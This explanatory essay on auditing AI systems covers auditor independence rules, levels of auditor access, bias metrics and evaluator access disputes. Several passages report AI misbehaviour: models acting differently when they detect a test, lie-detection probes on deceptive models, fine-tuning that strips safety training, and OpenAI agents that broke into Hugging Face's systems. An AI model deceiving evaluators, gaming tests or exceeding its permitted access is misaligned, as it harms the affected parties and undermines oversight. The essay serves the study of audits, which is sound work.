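Back-checks, in which a second firm repeats an auditor's work, would be easy to adopt for some AI audits. If an auditor reports that a CV-screening tool selects women at 0.82 times the rate of men, the second firm could redo the calculation from the same logs and find that the ratio is 0.6. The developer would have to keep the logs and a copy of the version the auditor tested, since an update could change the result.

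An auditor's opinion that the developer manages its risks well is harder to back-check than a pollution reading in Gujarat, where each pollutant had a legal limit and a standard way to measure it. Two careful auditors could disagree about whether the residual risk in a hiring tool is acceptable. If their pay depended on matching the back-checker, they would have a reason to guess what the back-checker thinks.

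Random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 firms were auditing plants in the sample, and a visit took about a day. Far fewer organisations can examine a large language model, and each needs time to learn how a particular developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work. Central payment is easier to apply to AI. Research money paid for the audits during the trial, but plants now pay a fixed charge, and a government could collect one from AI developers.

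None of this would achieve much unless someone acted on the findings. The Gujarat plants knew that the board would read the reports and could cut off their electricity. The board could also close plants for failing to submit an audit, yet about three in ten plants in the trial filed no report in a given year. A developer in a voluntary scheme could decline an auditor it did not like.

### California's registry and its voluntary verifiers

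On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any company to be audited. AB 1405 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry of auditors. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law.

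Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must list their certifications, name the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, but they need not take an examination. Auditors are themselves responsible for ensuring that their teams have the necessary skills, and the agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. Buyers can therefore use the registry to see how an auditor describes its work, but not to judge the quality of that work.

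An auditor may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not by itself count as such an interest. The auditor may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, but they may take one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months.

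Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The profession has long dealt with conflicts of interest, but experience with company accounts does not by itself qualify anyone to test a language model.

The auditor gives the client a report, which must set out the results, the audit's limitations and any important gaps in the auditor's access, but the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The agency may investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem. Auditors may not punish employees who report misconduct. These protections are useful, but the client still chooses the auditor, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

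The other law, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The same agency must publish criteria for them by 1 January 2028. Applicants must submit evidence of their competence and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, so designation should involve more vetting than registration does. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rule does not prevent the company from hiring a more lenient verifier the next year.

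Nobody has to use a verifier, but a developer may want to for legal reasons. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A careful developer might welcome that, but one that suspects its system has a serious flaw might prefer not to have a report on file.

CIO Dive reported that OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the outlet that she expected more required audits, and that audits work best when auditors have a defined set of expectations to check against. California has not yet set those expectations.

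### ISO certifiers and Virginia's study

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). A management system is the policies, objectives and processes by which a company governs its development or use of AI. A certificate would show that the supermarket had such a system, but the CV tool could still select too few women.

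In the final draft of the standard, ISO barred certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers could not conduct a client's internal audits either, even under another name. A certifier's team had to know about AI techniques, the relevant law and the client's line of business, though one person might not know all of this. Certifiers also needed insurance in proportion to their clients' turnover.

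California and ISO differ on whether an auditor should suggest fixes. California's AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. The ISO draft let certifiers point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions. California's approach is more helpful to a small developer that does not know how to fix its tool. Its drawback is that an auditor who returns a year later has to judge whether its own suggestion worked.

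Virginia is still considering whether to license auditors. According to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), the bill as introduced would have let independent verification organisations apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency. The enacted version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only orders the commission to study whether such a framework is feasible and report by 1 November 2026. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, which matters because a state cannot easily discipline verifiers if it cannot tell when their verdicts are wrong.

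### Standards boards, private regulators and inspectors

One proposal is for a public board to write the standards for AI audits. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission, with two members from business and the others from academia, civil society, labour and state government. The commission would have set a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it, and reviewed both at least once a year. Legislators removed the commission from the bill in August. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the removal and argued that even the remaining plan for verifiers was premature.

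BSA has a point that a board might write today's immature tests into official standards, although yearly reviews would reduce that danger. Without common standards, however, auditors can compete by choosing easier ones, and back-checkers have no fixed standard to check against. The United States has had a similar body in finance since 2002, a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Companies still hire their own auditors under that system, so a board would solve only part of the problem.

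The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". Governments would set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and those that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose their licences.

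This would spare governments from hiring every specialist themselves, and private regulators could change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. But companies would choose who judges them, as the Gujarat plants did. The proposal therefore depends on the government's ability to measure results for itself. For hiring tools, it could collect selection rates. For rare disasters, it might have no results to measure until one had happened, so a lax regulator could keep its licence for years.

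If government inspectors carried out the audits, companies would no longer choose their auditors or pay them a fee. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. Under his plan, the government could block the release of a model that failed safety tests, but a qualified third party would do the testing.

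Gujarat's experience suggests that relying on inspectors alone is risky. The state's pollution control board had its own inspectors and was responsible for about 20,000 plants, but their inspections seemed to be failing, so the High Court introduced private auditors in 1996. AI inspectorates would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies they inspect.

The trial supports having government assign and pay private auditors and repeat a sample of their audits. Repeating one audit in five would require far fewer specialists than having government do every audit itself, but those specialists would need the same access to logs and models as the auditors they were checking.

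## What auditors are allowed to see

Even an auditor the company does not choose or pay can miss a fault if the company controls the evidence. An audit of the supermarket's CV tool might use a few hundred test applications, a year of logs, or the model itself and interviews with its engineers, and each of these would expose different faults.

### Levels of access

The language model inside the CV tool is a neural network, which passes its input through successive layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training sets, and the activations are the intermediate values that each layer calculates for a given input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of the network the auditor can reach.

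| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do with the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Submit the same CV under a man's and a woman's name |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as probabilities or one layer's activations | See how close a rejected CV came to passing |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, run on the developer's servers, but no copy of the weights | Check whether the activations reveal an applicant's sex |
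| White-box | The whole model, including the weights | Retrain a copy and see which behaviours return |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, details of use, internal test results and help from staff | Find out whether the training CVs came mostly from men |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other levels. For example, a developer could keep its weights private but let the auditor see its training data and question its engineers.

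Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. With it, an auditor can submit test applications to establish how the current version of the CV tool treats women, which a description of the tool's design cannot do. The method works whatever is inside the system, and the auditor can try cases that no real applicant has yet presented. Cen and Alur add that the answers are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the company connects the auditor to the same system its customers use.

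### What outputs alone can miss

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access, first because there are too many possible inputs to test. Even if a CV consisted of only 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be 2^20, or more than a million, possible CVs. Auditors have to guess which ones to test, and they can easily miss a failure that only an unusual combination of facts triggers.

An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search more efficiently for inputs that make the system fail. Gradients measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and a program follows them step by step towards such an input. This works best on images, because a program can alter a pixel slightly but not a word, though researchers have found ways around this for language models. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks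 on closed models came from running such a search on an open model and trying the result on the closed one.

Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can collect examples of pandering, but failing to find any proves little. If no classifier can predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot will not treat the two differently. Finding such information in a system's activations is weaker evidence of a fault, because the system may not use it. For example, the CV tool's activations may reveal an applicant's sex even if that information doesn't affect the score. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques are imperfect.

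Auditors who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on a few new examples, can look for abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large language models this way. This matters most if outsiders may one day get the model's weights or be allowed to fine-tune it.

Training data and documents help auditors find the cause of a fault. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets directly found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Auditors who know what the developer has already tested can also spend their time on something else.

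When Google lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their paper mostly lists what deeper access makes possible and does not measure how much it improves a particular audit.

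### Answers that do not represent the system

A company that wanted to pass an audit could interfere with the evidence without changing the system it sells. It might recognise the auditor's account and connect it to a more cautious version. If it knew the test questions, it could correct only those answers and leave the underlying fault in place. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody at the company intends it.

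Genuine records can mislead too. In the supermarket's full logs, the tool selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men. Suppose the developer gives the auditor a hand-picked sample of genuine records, with 450 selected and 550 rejected women, and 750 selected and 750 rejected men. The selection rates in the sample are 45 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, so the ratio is 0.9 and the tool passes the four-fifths policy.

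The best protection depends on the kind of interference. Auditors are harder to single out if they send test applications through an ordinary customer's account, and the developer can't prepare for questions they keep secret. To guard against selective records, auditors need the full log or the right to draw a random sample from it. The supermarket's own count of interviews would provide a further check because it doesn't come from the developer.

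An auditor who has the model's weights can run it independently, so nobody can replace its answers before the auditor sees them. The auditor must still confirm that the weights belong to the version on sale, for example by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. Talking to engineers may also reveal that another version exists, which the auditor couldn't learn by testing the wrong one.

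### Access, queries and computing power compared

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an audit gains from deeper access to a model, more data and more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditing, and varied how much of the audited model a probe had access to, how many queries or transcripts it received, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, which stood for computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added numerical scores or probabilities, and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times and tested the probes on cases that were not in their training data.

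One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some towards a large gap and others towards a small one. The probe was given 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's responses. For all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

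The gap between the supermarket's selection rates, 30 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, is 0.20. If an auditor checks n women and n men, the standard error of the estimated gap is √(0.3 × 0.7/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n). With 50 of each it is about 0.10, half the size of the gap itself, and with 5,000 of each it is about 0.01. The auditor can estimate the gap from outputs alone and mainly needs more of them, so Google's preference for testing inputs and outputs looks reasonable for this kind of measurement.

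It fails when the developer falsifies the answers. In another task, Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and a simulated developer that sometimes reported the response to a different input. They chose substitute responses with the opposite decision but similar confidence. They scored each probe by the chance that it rated a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

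Probes given only the classifier's decisions scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, adding the raw score behind each decision raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.7, although that average includes the probes with the fewest queries. The simulated developer passed on real activations for the wrong input. A more determined developer might try to forge activations that fit the right input, which would be harder to do but also harder to detect.

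An auditor who asks only for outputs to measure a fairness gap assumes that those outputs are genuine. If the auditor has reason to doubt this, they need deeper access or records from a source the developer does not control.

Both tasks used classifiers far simpler than the systems that most worry regulators. Each classifier took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 parameters, while the largest probes had more than 200 times as many. No auditor will have that size advantage over a large language model. The probes also learned from labelled examples of falsified responses, which a real auditor would rarely have.

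For the remaining task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used four real language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The lies came from transcripts in which the model had been instructed to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. Seeing one hidden layer added 0.13 to the average score, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Seeing one layer also helped slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. The probes averaged 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, and 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. The benefit varied by model. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral.

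With full access and all the data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model denied knowing something after the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, and the detectors for two models did no better than chance on these lies. More training data often made the results on new kinds slightly worse. The detectors may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for some other reason. An auditor who reported the 0.99 without naming the kind of lie would give false assurance.

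Deeper access has worked in a less artificial setting. Goyal and colleagues cite a contest in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. They recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each audit purpose. That would suit the CV tool, because a yearly check of selection rates needs complete logs more than weights, while an investigation of suspected cheating needs more than the developer's own records.

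### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Outsiders have used even black-box access to extract a model's training data and to train rival models on its answers. Someone who copied the weights would have the product itself. Logs can also expose other people's private information. The supermarket's logs contain applicants' work histories and perhaps details of their health, and none of the applicants agreed to share this information with an auditor.

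Casper and colleagues argue that a company can grant deep access without letting the model's weights leave its servers. Auditors could write their tests on a mock model with mock data, and the company would then run the tests on the real ones. This is difficult because some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so they suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements would cover what the auditors remember. Casper and colleagues note that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since rival developers regularly try to recruit employees.

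The leading companies have promised such access but disagree with evaluators over the terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company, might take secrets to competitors. Two proposed safeguards were having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

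*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can state when the cuts are large.

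The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for broader terms. Evaluators would have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data, and could speak to staff one-to-one. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy or critical intellectual property. The paper also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

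These terms conflict with some of the companies' safeguards. An engineer is unlikely to speak candidly about a safety problem while a colleague watches. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect secrets but make audits harder to staff, because there are already few specialists. Redaction is the hardest issue, because the details a company values most may be the ones that explain a risk. Even if both sides act in good faith, someone has to decide which interest prevails, and without a law or an agreed standard, that will usually be the company.

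### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That summer, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate under restricted terms, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out those terms in unusual detail.

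The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether similar incidents had occurred. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often received it. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

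The visit was originally planned for two days, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts, and they revised their report substantially as a result. To test whether the set was complete, they took 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This is a useful check on selective evidence, though OpenAI also supplied the messages.

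OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models to analyse the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except a general account of the terms. The researchers wrote that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore give the findings considerable weight on the seven questions, but cannot treat them as a judgment of OpenAI's safety.

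### Research without the company's permission

Uninvited researchers usually have to use ordinary accounts, and their tests may break the terms of service. A company can then close the account or threaten to sue. Researchers who look for security holes in ordinary software have some protection from company promises, called safe harbours, and from established rules for reporting flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection for AI evaluation, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*.

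*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* proposes a legal and a technical safe harbor. The legal one would protect researchers who follow a company's rules for disclosing flaws and can later justify their actions in court. The technical one would protect them from having their accounts suspended or their queries limited, which the legal one would not prevent. For many researchers, losing an account is the more immediate danger, because it ends the study even if nobody sues.

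In the United States, researchers who test AI systems for bias may have less legal protection than those who test for security flaws. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking digital locks but has exceptions for security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that these exceptions probably do not cover someone who gets past encryption for another purpose, such as testing for discrimination. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, may create further liability.

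Companies can reduce these risks by authorising research in advance. The security firm HackerOne has published a standard authorisation called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (MSSP Alert, *HackerOne addresses the thorny issue of security testing AI systems*). It helps only where a company adopts it, and the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to adopt it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Their research must be about "systemic risks" in the EU, which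 include harm to fundamental rights, or about the platform's measures against those risks.

If the regulator approves the application, the platform must provide the data. The platform may object within 15 days that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request. The regulator decides whether to accept the proposal, so a company cannot withhold data simply by claiming a trade secret. Article 40 also requires platforms to let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, use data that is already public on the site.

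Researchers could use this right to study whether a very large professional network shows some job advertisements mainly to men. It would not give them access to the logs of the supermarket's CV-screening tool, because that tool is not an online platform.

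## How bias is measured

An auditor who has the supermarket's complete logs still has to decide what to calculate from them. The same tool can be biased by one measure and unbiased by another. Several measures also require facts that the logs may not contain, such as an applicant's race or how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### Selection rates and the impact ratio

The simplest measures use only who applied and who got through:

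- selection rate = applicants selected from a group ÷ all applicants from that group
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the rate of the group selected most often

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

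Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal selection rates, which means an impact ratio of 1 for every group. The four-fifths rule is looser. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on one group. The tool in the example just passes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb".

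The impact ratio can mislead when selection rates are very low or very high. If a tool selects 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.5, although the gap is only one percentage point. If it passes 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but women are five times as likely to be rejected. Auditors should therefore report the rates as well as the ratio.

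### How much of a gap is chance

If a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of being selected, regardless of sex, one group's impact ratio will still fall below 0.8 through luck alone in more than one in ten audits of 100 men and 100 women.

To allow for chance, an auditor can again use the standard error of the gap. With 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women selected, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 10-point gap, from about −4 to 24 points. The logs are therefore compatible with anything from a tool that slightly favours women to one that strongly favours men.

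With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 6 to 14 points, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the matching interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.73 to 0.88, so even 2,000 applicants are too few to tell whether the tool's true impact ratio is above or below the four-fifths threshold.

In very large samples, by contrast, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. With a million applicants in each group and selection rates near one half, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant, although the impact ratio would be above 0.99. A significance test shows only whether chance could explain a gap, and someone still has to judge whether the gap is big enough to matter.

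### Small and overlapping groups

If the even-handed tool assesses only 20 applicants from each of two groups, one group's ratio will fall below 0.8 in 46 per cent of audits. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold causes false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a test that changes with group size. For large groups, it compares the gap with its standard error. For small ones, it uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible selection rates and updates it with the few cases available.

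The same approach gives the smallest disparity an audit could detect. With 20 people in each group and rates near one half, an observed gap must exceed about 31 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An auditor who finds a 15-point gap in such data should report the result as inconclusive, not as a pass or as evidence of discrimination.

Small groups are hard to avoid in an audit, because bias may affect only people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 40 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50 per cent, and so do Black and white applicants, so an auditor who checked sex and race separately would find no disparity. Yet the impact ratio for Black women compared with white women is 40/60 = 0.67.

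Each further characteristic divides the applicants into smaller groups. Two sexes and the seven racial and ethnic categories that US employers report to the government make 14 groups, and adding five age bands makes 70, some of which will have only a few members. An auditor who compares all of them will find some large gaps by chance, and should use a stricter test for each comparison to allow for that.

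New York City's rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids publishing figures that are mostly noise, but Gerchick and colleagues found that it often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. Combining several years of logs would be better than leaving these groups out, provided the tool had not changed much over those years.

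### The choice of cut-off

Many tools score each applicant and let the employer decide what score is high enough for an interview. For these tools, New York requires auditors to count how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. An employer with 5,000 applicants for 50 jobs will use a much higher cut-off, and the impact ratio at that cut-off may be very different.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve of the same width, but the men's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. About 54 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent, about 6.0 per cent of men and 4.0 per cent of women get interviews. The ratio is then 0.66, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule at the cut-off the employer uses, even though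 it passes at the median.

The supermarket's auditor should therefore use the cut-off the supermarket applies, and test nearby ones in case the supermarket changes it. If the auditor can pick one cut-off after seeing the results, the developer will obviously prefer the one that makes the system look least biased.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Auditors often leave these applicants out, which is harmless only if the tool selected them at the same rate as others of the same race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues instead calculate how much including them could change the result.

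Take a group with 40 selected out of 100 known applicants, and 50 further applicants whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate would be lowest if all 50 belonged to it and the tool had rejected every one. It would be highest if all 50 belonged to it and the tool had selected every one. In general, with x unknown applicants:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

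Here the rate lies between 40/150 = 0.27 and 90/150 = 0.60. If the most selected group, which serves as the reference, has a rate of 0.5, the impact ratio lies between 0.53 and 1.2. The ratio of 0.8 calculated from known applicants alone is therefore consistent with a serious disparity or with none at all. A ratio above 1 would mean that the group was selected at a higher rate than the reference group.

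These bounds are deliberately extreme. The applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one, and the calculation holds the reference rate fixed even though some of them may belong to the reference group. Even so, the bounds show that a published ratio may establish little. By this calculation, most of the ratios in New York's published audits could be below 0.8.

An auditor with full logs can narrow the range, because the logs show whom the tool selected even when they do not show race or sex. Suppose it selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants. At worst, the 30 it rejected all belong to the group and the 20 it selected do not, so the group's rate is 40/130 and the ratio is 0.62. At best, only the 20 selected belong to the group, so the rate is 60/120 and the ratio is 1.0. The range is now more than 40 per cent narrower, but it still includes 0.8.

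### Inferring race from names and addresses

Auditors can also estimate missing demographic data. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race by combining census figures on the racial make-up of surnames and neighbourhoods. US regulators have used it to look for discrimination in car loans, because lenders are generally not allowed to ask those borrowers about their race.

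Suppose that 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, ignoring other groups. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood where 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans live. Multiplying gives weights of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6/2.2, or 73 per cent. The calculation assumes that among people of the same race, a surname does not help predict where someone lives.

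If the auditor then labels everyone with their most probable race, some labels will be wrong, and random mistakes make the groups look more alike than they are. For example, two groups of equal size with true selection rates of 50 and 38 per cent have an impact ratio of 0.76. If the method mislabels one person in five from each group, the measured rates become 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 38 = 47.6 per cent and 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 50 = 40.4 per cent. The measured ratio is 0.85, so a tool that should fail the four-fifths rule passes it.

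Mistakes that are not random can exaggerate a gap instead. The method tends to label Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. If the tool also scores those applicants' CVs highly, perhaps because they went to better-funded schools, the error moves successful Black applicants into the white group, which lowers the measured rate for Black applicants and raises the rate for white applicants.

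An auditor can check estimates of applicants' race against the answers of those who stated it, although people who answer the question may differ from those who don't. The estimates are more useful for finding patterns across thousands of people than for judging one person. It is usually better to ask applicants their race directly, explain why, and keep their answers from recruiters.

### Measures that need to know who was qualified

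Selection rates take no account of whether the tool chose the right people. Other measures compare its decisions with the truth, which for the CV tool means whether an applicant could do the job:

- false positive rate (FPR) = unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people
- false negative rate (FNR), or share of missed cases = qualified people rejected ÷ all qualified people
- positive predictive value (PPV) = qualified people selected ÷ everyone selected

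A tool has equal error rates if its FPR and FNR are each the same for every group. It has predictive parity if its PPV is the same for every group, so being selected is equally good evidence of ability whichever group the applicant belongs to.

In hiring, nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. The supermarket can estimate predictive value from the people it hired, if it trusts their managers' ratings, but it can't count the good applicants it turned away. This is one practical reason audits of hiring tools rely heavily on selection rates.

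### Why the measures conflict

Even with perfect records, a tool usually cannot satisfy all these measures at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this with an equation that links them. Let p be the share of a group who are qualified, known as its base rate. From a group of N people, the tool selects pN(1 − FNR) who are qualified. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV who are not. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by the number in the group, (1 − p)N, gives:

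FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups, but the share of qualified people (p) differs between them, its false positive rates must differ too, unless it never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one.

The table compares two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people, with 50 per cent qualified in group A and 20 per cent in group B. In the first two columns of figures, both groups have a predictive value of 80 per cent and a missed-case rate of 20 per cent. The last column shows group B with its decisions changed so that both error rates match those of group A.

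| | Group A | Group B, equal predictive value | Group B, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified people selected | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Unqualified people selected | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Missed cases (FNR) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Predictive value (PPV) | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 32% |

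If predictive value is equal across the groups, an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to be selected as one in group B. Equal error rates remove that difference, but then half the people selected from group B are unqualified. The impact ratio is below 0.8 in both cases. To reach demographic parity at group A's selection rate, the tool would have to select 500 people from group B, at most 200 of whom would be qualified.

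Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first, "calibration within groups", means that among people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70 per cent are qualified, and likewise for every other score. The second requires qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for unqualified people.

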